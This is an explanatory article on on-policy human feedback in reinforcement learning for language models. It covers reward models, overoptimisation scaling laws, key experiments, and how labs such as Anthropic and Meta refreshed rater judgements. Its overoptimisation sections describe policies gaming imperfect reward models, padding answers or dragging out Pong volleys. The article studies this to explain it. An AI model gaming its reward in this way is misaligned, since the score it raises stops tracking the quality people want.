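# On-policy human feedback in reinforcement learning: whether it can be scaled, and why frontier training rarely uses it

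## What counts as on-policy human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, after the models have learned to predict text and imitate example answers. When the scores are based on people's opinions of the model's output, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: feedback collection, reward modelling (training a second model to imitate people's evaluations) and policy optimisation (changing the language model so that the second model scores its output highly).

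Human feedback is on-policy when people judge what a model produces while reinforcement learning is changing it, and their judgements guide the next changes. The alternative is to collect judgements once, on the output of an earlier model, and train against that fixed set.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and generates a rollout, a complete attempt at the task that can range from a single answer to hours of work with tools. The rollout then gets a numerical score, called the reward. An optimisation algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the slightly changed policy receives the next prompts.

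Real training handles many rollouts per step. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early example from OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise articles. The policy produced 2 million rollouts in batches of 512, or about 3,900 steps.

The adjustment itself follows a rule called the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives its general shape, which for a whole rollout comes to:

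$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the rollout, and $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. The probability of the rollout given the prompt is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes the rollout more likely. The number $\Psi$ measures how good the rollout was. The resulting parameter change, $\Delta\theta$, makes the rollout more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

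$\Psi$ is usually the reward minus a baseline. One common baseline is the average reward of the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. If two of four attempts at a programming problem pass the test and earn 1, while the other two fail and earn 0, $\Psi$ is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for each success and 0 − 2/3 = −2/3 for each failure.

The term "on-policy" comes from the fact that the formula describes an average over rollouts that the current policy produces. Rollouts from an older version, another model or a person are off-policy, and an average over them doesn't describe the model that the algorithm is about to change. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, can still use slightly off-policy rollouts. It takes several steps on one batch and corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each rollout's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the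 current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO also clips that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

### Where the reward comes from

The formula does not specify where the reward comes from. A verifiable reward comes from a program, such as a test that code must pass or a check that a final answer matches the known one. An AI grader is a language model that scores rollouts, usually against a written rubric. Human feedback comes from raters, people paid to judge rollouts, who choose between two outputs, give a score or write a critique. People also write the tests and rubrics, but of the three sources, only human feedback requires a person to look at the model's output and evaluate it.

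Raters cannot judge every rollout. For each summarisation model, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human judgements and generated 2 million rollouts, or about one judgement for every 33 rollouts. A reward model learns to predict the raters' judgements and then scores rollouts in the raters' place.

Its usual foundation is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output to the other:

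$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. If these are 2 and 1, then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 7 and 6 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. This suits human raters, since Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute numbers. The researchers asked them to choose among four outputs instead.

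Fitting the reward model means raising the probability it assigns to the choices raters made. The correction is larger when the model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. If the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen and the rater picks A, the two scores move apart with a weight of 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability). If the rater picks B, the scores move towards each other with a weight of 0.73.

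The policy gradient can then use the prediction directly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, bases $\Psi$ on the predicted probability minus one half. In the example, output A gets +0.23 and output B gets −0.23, even if no person has seen either one.

That substitution works only while new outputs resemble the ones people judged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore penalised KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Training beyond that range leads to overoptimisation, where the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

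### Live, periodic and static judgements

Lambert points out that "on-policy" in reinforcement learning means data from the most recent version of the policy, but that people sometimes use it more loosely for preference data, to mean data from the current family of models. One of his examples is a set of comparisons between outputs of a model that has been trained to imitate example answers, collected for the RLHF stage that follows. Those comparisons are on-policy for the first update, but by the thousandth the outputs they compare come from an outdated version of the model.

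Human feedback can be live, periodic or static, depending on how fresh it is relative to the policy being trained. Feedback is live if raters judge the rollouts from each update. It is periodic if raters judge the latest policy's outputs every few days or weeks and the developers refit the reward model each time. It is static if all the judgements predate the training run.

| Degree | Who scores each rollout | How old the judgements are | What reaches the policy |
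|---|---|---|---|
| Live | A rater, or a reward model refitted with every batch of judgements | A few updates at most | A person's verdict on the rollout itself, or a prediction fitted to verdicts on outputs of nearly the same policy |
| Periodic | A reward model that stays fixed between refits | Days to weeks, often hundreds of updates | A prediction that suited a recent version of the policy and suits it less with each update until the next refit |
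| Static | A reward model that stays fixed for the whole run | Older than the run, by weeks or by years | A prediction extrapolated from the outputs of the starting model or of other models |

These degrees resemble distinctions that researchers already draw. Casper and colleagues note that practitioners either repeat the steps of RLHF in sequence or run them at the same time, which roughly corresponds to periodic and live feedback. Asghari and colleagues compare "offline", "periodic" and "online" algorithms. The offline algorithm collects every choice on outputs from the starting policy. The periodic algorithm collects 400 batches of 64 choices, 25,600 in all, before it retrains the reward model and the policy and starts sampling from the new policy. The online algorithm updates both models after every 64 choices.

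Feedback can be live without a rater judging every rollout, as long as the judgements keep pace with the policy. In the online version, the policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and only two are sent out for a choice between them. The newly updated reward model then scores all sixteen, and the algorithm trains the policy on the judged pair and on the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

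Some arrangements fall between the rows of the table. In the summarisation runs that Ziegler and colleagues called "online", workers at the data company Scale AI labelled samples from the changing policy throughout training. The researchers fitted the reward model before training and refitted it 19 times during the run, so each version was used for about 200 batches on average. The scheme is therefore periodic, though with a short period. They also kept at least 1,000 queries open at all times and paused training whenever the labels fell behind a schedule that required three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point of the run.

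Commercial feedback tends to be periodic. Lambert describes vendors who deliver judgements in weekly batches, with smaller contracts typically lasting six weeks. It counts as periodic only if the developer gives the raters a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) each week. If the developer keeps the original checkpoint for all six weeks and trains afterwards, the batches form a static dataset.

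Calendar age is only a proxy for the number of updates since the judgement. If training stops for a month while raters work, their judgements don't become less on-policy during that month. But a judgement made this morning can be off-policy if the rater compared outputs from other companies' models.

### On-policy rollouts without on-policy judgements

Whether the current policy wrote the rollouts is a separate question from whether anyone has judged that policy's output, though discussions of on-policy training often merge the two. Besides their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues ran an offline variant in which the reward model learned only from human judgements of the original language model's samples. The policy still generated the rollouts for its own updates, so they were as on-policy as in the online runs, but no new human judgements were collected as the policy changed.

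PPO and related algorithms more or less guarantee fresh rollouts, because they learn from recently generated samples rather than a long archive of old ones. Large systems loosen this a little for speed, with one group of chips generating rollouts while another computes updates. Lambert's Interconnects post *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* lists how far the data has drifted off-policy among the main difficulties of such systems, and the chapter summary from his publisher, Manning, mentions tolerating a slight drift. Engineers thus watch the age of rollouts closely. Controlling the age of human judgements as closely would require people to give feedback at the pace of training.

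With verifiable rewards, the policy writes every rollout and a program scores it, so the rollouts are on-policy but no human judges them. The same is true when an AI grader scores them against a fixed rubric. Lambert describes a shift in the field from RLHF towards reasoning training with verifiable rewards, which suggests that most current reinforcement learning of language models uses on-policy rollouts and no on-policy human judgements. This is only an inference, and Lambert also writes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models, let alone how old the human data is.

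### Hard cases

Much human influence on training is harder to classify than a rater's choice between two answers. It counts as on-policy human feedback if a person evaluated an output of the current policy, or of a very recent version of it, and that evaluation changed the policy's later updates.

If an expert reads last week's rollouts, notices that the policy pads its reports with invented references, and rewrites the AI grader's rubric to penalise them, that is periodic feedback. The judgement is a week old, but it concerns the policy in training and reaches it through every score the grader gives from then on. The grader applies this general rule to thousands of rollouts that the expert never opens, so the expert has wide influence, but the check on any single rollout is only as good as the grader. If the expert had written the same rubric from the task description before training began,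 it would belong with the static methods, and strictly it would not be a judgement of output.

When a user of the product, rather than a paid rater, rejects a code suggestion, they have evaluated an output. If the company updates the deployed model on such rejections every few days, the feedback is periodic, and with a short enough cycle it approaches live. If the company saves the rejections to train a successor, they are static by the time that training starts. They may also never be used for training. Lambert notes that some applications use the preferences they collect from users only to compare models. A rejection is also ambiguous, since the user may have disliked the code or just changed plans.

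A developer might try several checkpoints from one run and keep the one with the best answers. The outputs are fresh and the evaluator is human, but the judgement never enters the policy gradient. If training continues from the chosen checkpoint, the choice is periodic feedback that carries very little information. For example, Asghari and colleagues' offline method saves the policy every 160 batches and keeps whichever version does best on a test set. A full run of 200,000 prompts produces about twenty candidates. A choice among twenty carries a little over four bits of information, whereas each choice between two outputs can carry up to one bit, and a training run can use many thousands of those choices. If the developer ships the chosen checkpoint without further training, the choice is evaluation, because there are no later updates for it to influence.

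A rater's corrections to an AI grader can be live, periodic or static feedback. They are live for a current rollout if the rater sees the grader's score and overrules it before the update. They are periodic if the developers collect them and adjust the grader once a week. They are static if the rater checks the grader against a fixed collection of old outputs before the run, even though this improves the grader.

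The DeepMind experiment is hard to classify because its "human" choices come from a simulator. Asghari and colleagues built the simulator on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained it on real human feedback, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to simulate choices between the policy's answers. The algorithm receives new choices with every update, so its feedback is live. But the people who provided the simulator's training data had finished before the run began and never saw this policy's answers, so the human feedback is static. The same is true of any AI grader that scores new rollouts based on old human judgements.

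## Why judgements of current outputs are worth more than old ones

Old judgements become less useful as training changes what the policy writes. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B last month, A is presumably still the better of the two, but the policy may no longer write anything like either. The reward model then has to extrapolate from the old judgements to score the new outputs, and the longer training continues on those judgements, the more the reward depends on extrapolation.

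### How training exposes a reward model's mistakes

Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 200 words, all from the policy at the start of a run, and usually prefer the longer one because it contains more information. A reward model trained on these choices will favour longer answers. This works well within that range, and a test on new answers from the same policy would show that the reward model predicts raters' choices accurately.

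Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the answers get longer. By 600 words a rater would complain about padding, but the reward model was not trained on any judgements of 600-word answers, and its scores keep rising with length. The policy therefore settles on the kind of answer that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example of this failure, and reports that optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

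Random errors cause trouble too, because optimisation favours answers whose scores are too high. If the policy generates sixteen equally good answers and the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 0.88 points on average. Training then reinforces that answer even though it is no better than the others.

But random error of this kind can't make the policy worse. Gao and colleagues show that when true quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score:

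$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the share is 80%, so quality rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising. The researchers therefore attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as the 600-word answers. Fresh judgements directly correct the reward model's errors on such outputs. Once raters have marked down some of the 600-word answers, the reward model can be refitted on data that includes evidence against padding.

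### Old judgements in Pong

The best-known demonstration predates RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots without using the game score or any other programmed reward. Instead, raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one with the better behaviour.

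The policy played the game and learned from predicted rewards. At the same time, the system sent pairs of clips of the policy's play to a rater, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The reward model averaged the predictions of a small group of neural networks, and the system favoured pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most.

The researchers collected 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Raters took three to five seconds over each comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The robots performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games but not others, and with human raters it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also made 900 comparisons themselves to teach a simulated robot to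 do backflips, for which they had no programmed reward.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. In one version, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program with access to the true reward chose between the clips in these tests, so rater error can't explain the results. The policies did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because an untrained player loses points constantly and rarely wins one, so the early clips contained little information about scoring. The researchers concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

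Some readers later objected that the experiment lacked a KL penalty, which would have kept the policy close to the behaviour that the reward model had learned from. The objection is reasonable for language models, which can already write decent answers when reinforcement learning starts and so lose little by staying close to their starting point. It is less convincing for Pong, because that policy started from random play, and a penalty strong enough to keep it within the range of the early clips would also have stopped it from learning the game.

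### How far one set of judgements can take a policy

Measuring overoptimisation in language models takes more human judgements than researchers can easily afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label which output was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

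For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this law:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves with $d$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

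The best place to stop is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, values chosen for illustration, then $d^* = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$, which is a KL divergence of about 106, and the gain in gold reward is about 3.1. If training continues past that point, gold reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. At $d \approx 28$, the policy is no better than when it started.

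Fresh judgements change the calculation because each new reward model starts from the current policy. Suppose developers collect $k$ sets of judgements, each on the outputs of the latest policy, and the policy covers a distance of $d/k$ on each set. The total gain is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than with a single set. With the same illustrative constants, the law predicts these gains:

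| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain with one set of judgements | Gain with four sets, each on the latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| 41.2 | about 1,700 | −4.8 | 12.4 |

With four sets, the best stopping distance and the best gain are both four times as large. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every new reward model is as good near the new policy as the first one was near the starting policy, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. They also expect the law to break down over short distances. In the example, more than ten sets at a distance of 10.3 would give a larger gain than $\alpha d$, as if the errors were helping the policy.

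In the same experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier, much like ending the run early, but whatever its strength, it didn't change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a penalty can keep a policy near the peak of the curve but, unlike fresh judgements, doesn't raise the peak.

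Developers could also collect a larger set of judgements before training. That helps, but by less and less. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

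where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible outputs and $p$ is the share of those outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. A set of $M$ comparisons says something about at most $2M$ outputs, so the best a policy can do is to pick the best of them. For normally distributed quality, the best of a thousand outputs is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, while the best of a million is only about 4.9 above.

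The formula also gives a limit on how far the policy can usefully move on a fixed set of comparisons. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, so doubling $M$ extends it by only about 0.7. Moving past this limit risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using small Qwen3 reward models, a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and this quantity rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. It fit the data far better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, though for the smallest reward model it was barely distinguishable from $\log M$. The tests selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model rather than training a policy. The theory also assumes that earlier results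 aren't used to choose which outputs to compare, and the researchers leave adaptive collection to future work. The paper therefore shows that enlarging a static set adds little, but it doesn't measure the benefit of fresh judgements.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods adjust the policy to favour the chosen output in each pair over the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' law also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

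### New rollouts with old judgements

Some of the benefit of on-policy training comes from fresh rollouts and requires no new judgements. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) studied this. Its offline method trained the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Its online method used the same comparisons to train a preference model, which then chose between pairs of outputs from the current policy. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters and judged the final results. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

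On all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online method reached a higher peak. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of outputs | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on the chat data, where the gap nearly closed |
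| The offline outputs are too poor | Replace them with outputs from a strong, fully trained online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| The preference model is better than the offline policy at telling good outputs from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy at this with the quality of its writing | The preference model was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its writing |
| Training against rejected outputs does harm | Train only on the preferred outputs | The gap mostly remained, though shuffled online data now did about as well as online training |
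| Larger policies would close the gap | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but didn't close |

None of these explains the whole gap, although wider coverage explained more of it when the policy trained only on preferred outputs and when the policy was larger. Offline training improved most reliably when the data was close to the starting policy and at least one output in each pair came from that policy.

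The preference model's accuracy on the policy's latest outputs declined over the run, as those outputs became less like the ones in the original comparisons. The researchers also shuffled the saved online data, so that the policy trained on pairs from earlier or later in the run. Performance held steady when the pairs were only slightly out of order, but dropped with heavier shuffling.

Both methods relied on the same original comparisons, so the gap between them can't come from extra information about what raters want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, shows formally that sampling from the policy creates no new information about preferences, but there was still a gap in its experiments. With GPT-4o as the judge, a summarisation model with 1.4 billion parameters beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time after offline DPO and 56.1% after an online version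 that used the same comparisons. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn to judge summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that simple standard.

A laboratory can thus get part of the on-policy advantage by using old judgements with fresh rollouts, but this provides no new information about outputs no rater has seen. The preference model's falling accuracy suggests that this information becomes more valuable as training goes on.

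### Why each round makes the next more informative

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain the advantage of fresh judgements mathematically. Their explanation depends on coverage, a measure of how well the outputs that raters see represent those of the ideal policy.

Suppose the ideal policy sometimes includes a worked example in its answers and sometimes doesn't, depending on the question. If the starting policy almost never includes one, raters will rarely see a pair of answers that differs in this respect, and their choices will say little about when worked examples help. Kim and colleagues describe each output by a list of numerical features and compare how much those features vary under the two policies. The coverage number $C$ is the smallest number for which

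$$V(\text{ideal policy}) \preceq C \cdot V(\text{sampling policy})$$

where $V$ is the covariance of the features, and the symbol $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds for every combination of features. With a single feature whose variance is 0.2 under the ideal policy and 0.002 under the sampling policy, $C$ is 100. A high number means poor coverage.

With on-policy feedback, the first batch of judgements moves the policy somewhat closer to the ideal. The new policy's outputs have better coverage, so the next batch of the same size contains more information and moves the policy closer still. The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor in each round, so reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of judgements proportional to $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If all the judgements are of the starting policy's outputs, the number needed in the worst case is proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$.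 For an error of 0.01, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 4.6, while $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures illustrate how the requirements grow but don't estimate how many judgements a real project would need.

The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, that the policy has a simple mathematical form, and that each batch is large enough to guarantee progress. Real raters and real language models satisfy these conditions only loosely. Kim and colleagues also report experiments in which on-policy DPO outperformed off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

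Their theory doesn't require feedback after every small update, because the policy learns from a whole batch before the next collection begins. They also describe a way of choosing outputs for comparison that reaches the target in two rounds, because it includes informative outputs that the policy would seldom produce by itself.

### Success with older judgements

*Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides the best early evidence that feedback needn't be live. The team alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining their models on everything collected so far, with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones. The slow schedule succeeded, though the repeated batches made the feedback periodic rather than static. The penalty alone can't explain the improvement over the earlier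 work of Ziegler and colleagues, who also used one. Larger models and more careful labelling are more likely causes.

The same project also showed overoptimisation. When the researchers weakened the penalty and let the policy move further, raters at first liked the summaries more and then liked them less, even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Collecting judgements in large batches worked as long as the policy's outputs stayed similar to the ones raters had judged.

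Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that online training works well partly because it resembles the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, from behavioural economics, holds that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate that of ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues argue that training on the policy's own outputs comes closer to this perceived distribution than training on arbitrary old data, and that the clipping in PPO-style algorithms imitates part of the distortion.

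If so, a training method could imitate human perception directly and use data from any source. The "humanline" method makes two changes to existing algorithms. After each step, it sets the reference model to the previous version of the policy. It also limits how far the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can differ between the policy and the reference model, with different limits for increases and decreases.

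In tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, ordinary online training produced instruction-following win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of ordinary offline training, and the humanline method matched the online win rates using the same offline data. In mathematics, the policy could generate new training data up to 64 times less often without losing performance.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that training data must always come from the latest policy. But Liu and colleagues found only that some offline dataset consistently matched online training, not that any offline dataset would, and they call this "an empirical regularity, not a guarantee". The mathematics result concerns only the age of rollouts, because a program can check a new answer as reliably as an old one. A reward model trained on old human judgements is not as reliable on new outputs.

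### How fresh judgements must be

The evidence favours periodic feedback over static feedback, but it doesn't show that judgements must be live. Tang and colleagues found that slightly old data did no harm, and Stiennon and colleagues succeeded with large batches. Under Gao and colleagues' law, the benefit of extra rounds also shrinks quickly. At a distance of 10.3 in the earlier example, going from one set of judgements to two adds about 2.1 to the gold reward. Adding another 2.1 takes two more sets, and adding 2.1 again takes four more.

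The right interval between collections of judgements depends on how far the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, the distance $d$, therefore grows roughly in proportion to the steps, so collecting judgements at even intervals of training is a sensible default. With a strong penalty the policy moves less, and the intervals can be longer. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons most often early in training and gradually less often afterwards, which suits a policy that starts from random play and changes fastest at the beginning. For language models, Meta likewise collected judgements periodically during the development of Llama 2.

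All of these experiments use short outputs, such as summaries, chat answers and two-second clips, so they don't show how quickly judgements go out of date when a policy works for hours with tools. In such long tasks, a small early change in the policy's behaviour could lead to a very different result.

A developer can measure staleness, however, by asking raters to compare a few hundred pairs of the policy's latest outputs and checking how often the reward model predicts their choices. With 400 comparisons and an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a ten-point drop would be easy to detect. Those 400 comparisons are less than 2% of the 25,600 that Asghari and colleagues' periodic algorithm collects between refits, and the developer can then pay for a full new set only when a reward model trained on the old one no longer predicts raters' choices well.

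## How often laboratories have used it

Periodic human feedback was standard for the best-documented chat models of 2022 to 2024. Anthropic and Meta gave raters new versions of their models every week or every few weeks, and Meta collected more than a million judgements this way for Llama 2. None of the pipelines that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team described in most detail used live feedback, in which people rate every rollout during reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, comes closer, but it trains on users' reactions rather than raters' judgements.

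Live on-policy human feedback is therefore rare, but periodic feedback for chat models is not. Too little is public about how laboratories train their current agents to say whether on-policy human feedback is rare there too.

### Weekly batches and longer rounds

OpenAI's early pipeline relied mostly on static human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to optimise the policy against it.

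A developer can repeat the last two steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the best current policy each time. In practice, most of the researchers' comparisons came from policies trained only to imitate example answers, and "some" came from policies trained with PPO. That wording suggests that the PPO policies supplied much less than half. The 31,000 prompts for the PPO stage had no human labels.

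Anthropic collected fresh human judgements more systematically. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid raters to chat with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn, the rater saw two replies and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one if the task was to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic first collected about 140,000 comparisons without using any policy trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the replies came from a language model trained to imitate a well-prompted assistant. For others, the same model usually wrote sixteen replies and a reward model picked the best. Then, for about five weeks, Anthropic gave raters policies trained by reinforcement learning, which it updated roughly once a week. This phase added 22,000 comparisons, about 14% of the total, all of them about helpfulness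 and none about harmful behaviour.

Meta worked on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023). Raters wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred one. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding raters and the raters became faster with practice. The total was 1,418,091, of which 45% came in the last three weeks. Over the same period Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, an average of nearly three batches per version.

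Meta collected human feedback for Llama 3 in six rounds, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). After each round it had raters compare answers from several of its newest models, and made the prompts harder as the models improved. Raters could also edit the answer they preferred, which produced a third, better answer to learn from. General English conversation made up 82% of the comparisons. Code, other languages, and reasoning and tool use each made up 5% to 7%.

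| Model | Refresh of human judgements | Number or mix of judgements | How the policy learned from them | Degree of freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Some comparisons on PPO-trained policies | Rankings for 33,000 training prompts | PPO against a reward model | Mostly static, partly periodic |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 new comparisons beside 140,000 older ones | PPO, with a new policy for each iteration | Static, then periodic |
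| Llama 2 | 14 weekly batches, five policy versions | 1,418,091 comparisons | Imitation of its own best answers, with PPO added late | Periodic |
| Llama 3 | Six rounds | 82% general English conversation | Imitation of its own best answers, then DPO | Periodic |

### Why the developers collected new judgements

*Llama 2* reports that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the policy's outputs change. Meta therefore collected comparisons on the latest version of the chat model before each new round of tuning.

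Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had measured the problem by splitting their static comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did. The researchers attributed the gap to a shortage of judgements on high-scoring answers, which the early models had rarely written. A policy trained to score highly would produce such answers, and raters could then compare them.

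They also tested whether the refresh helped by training two policies with identical settings, each from a set of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. One set contained only comparisons on the original, imitation-trained model. The other contained about 15,000 comparisons each from the original model, the best-of-sixteen procedure and the policies trained by reinforcement learning. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained from the mixed set.

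This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from a large model and real raters. But it doesn't isolate the value of on-policy judgements, since the best-of-sixteen comparisons may have produced part of the gain. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the quality of their raters improved during the project, which would favour the later data whether or not it was on-policy.

Weekly refreshes didn't eliminate overoptimisation either. Raters liked the refreshed policies better as training progressed, but the improvement did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's outputs, so even in a week a policy could change enough to make its reward model less reliable.

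Comparisons also became harder as the models improved. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of raters' choices on the original model's replies, 70% on best-of-sixteen replies and 67% on those from policies trained by reinforcement learning. During the Llama 2 project, raters increasingly marked one answer as only negligibly better or said they were unsure. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of raters' choices when they strongly preferred one answer for its helpfulness, but only 55%, close to chance, when they had almost no preference.

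For Llama 3, Meta discarded comparisons in which raters had only a slight preference. Under that rule, each batch yields fewer usable comparisons as the policy improves, because more of the pairs are too close. A developer must then pay for more comparisons or find harder prompts. Meta did both over the two projects.

### How directly the judgements reached the policy

At each iteration of their periodic schedule, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a new reward model and then a new policy, instead of having raters follow a single policy as it kept learning. The earlier calculation from Gao and colleagues' law, in which four sets of judgements greatly extended the useful range of training, assumed that the policy continues from where it stopped, but each of Anthropic's new policies had to start over.

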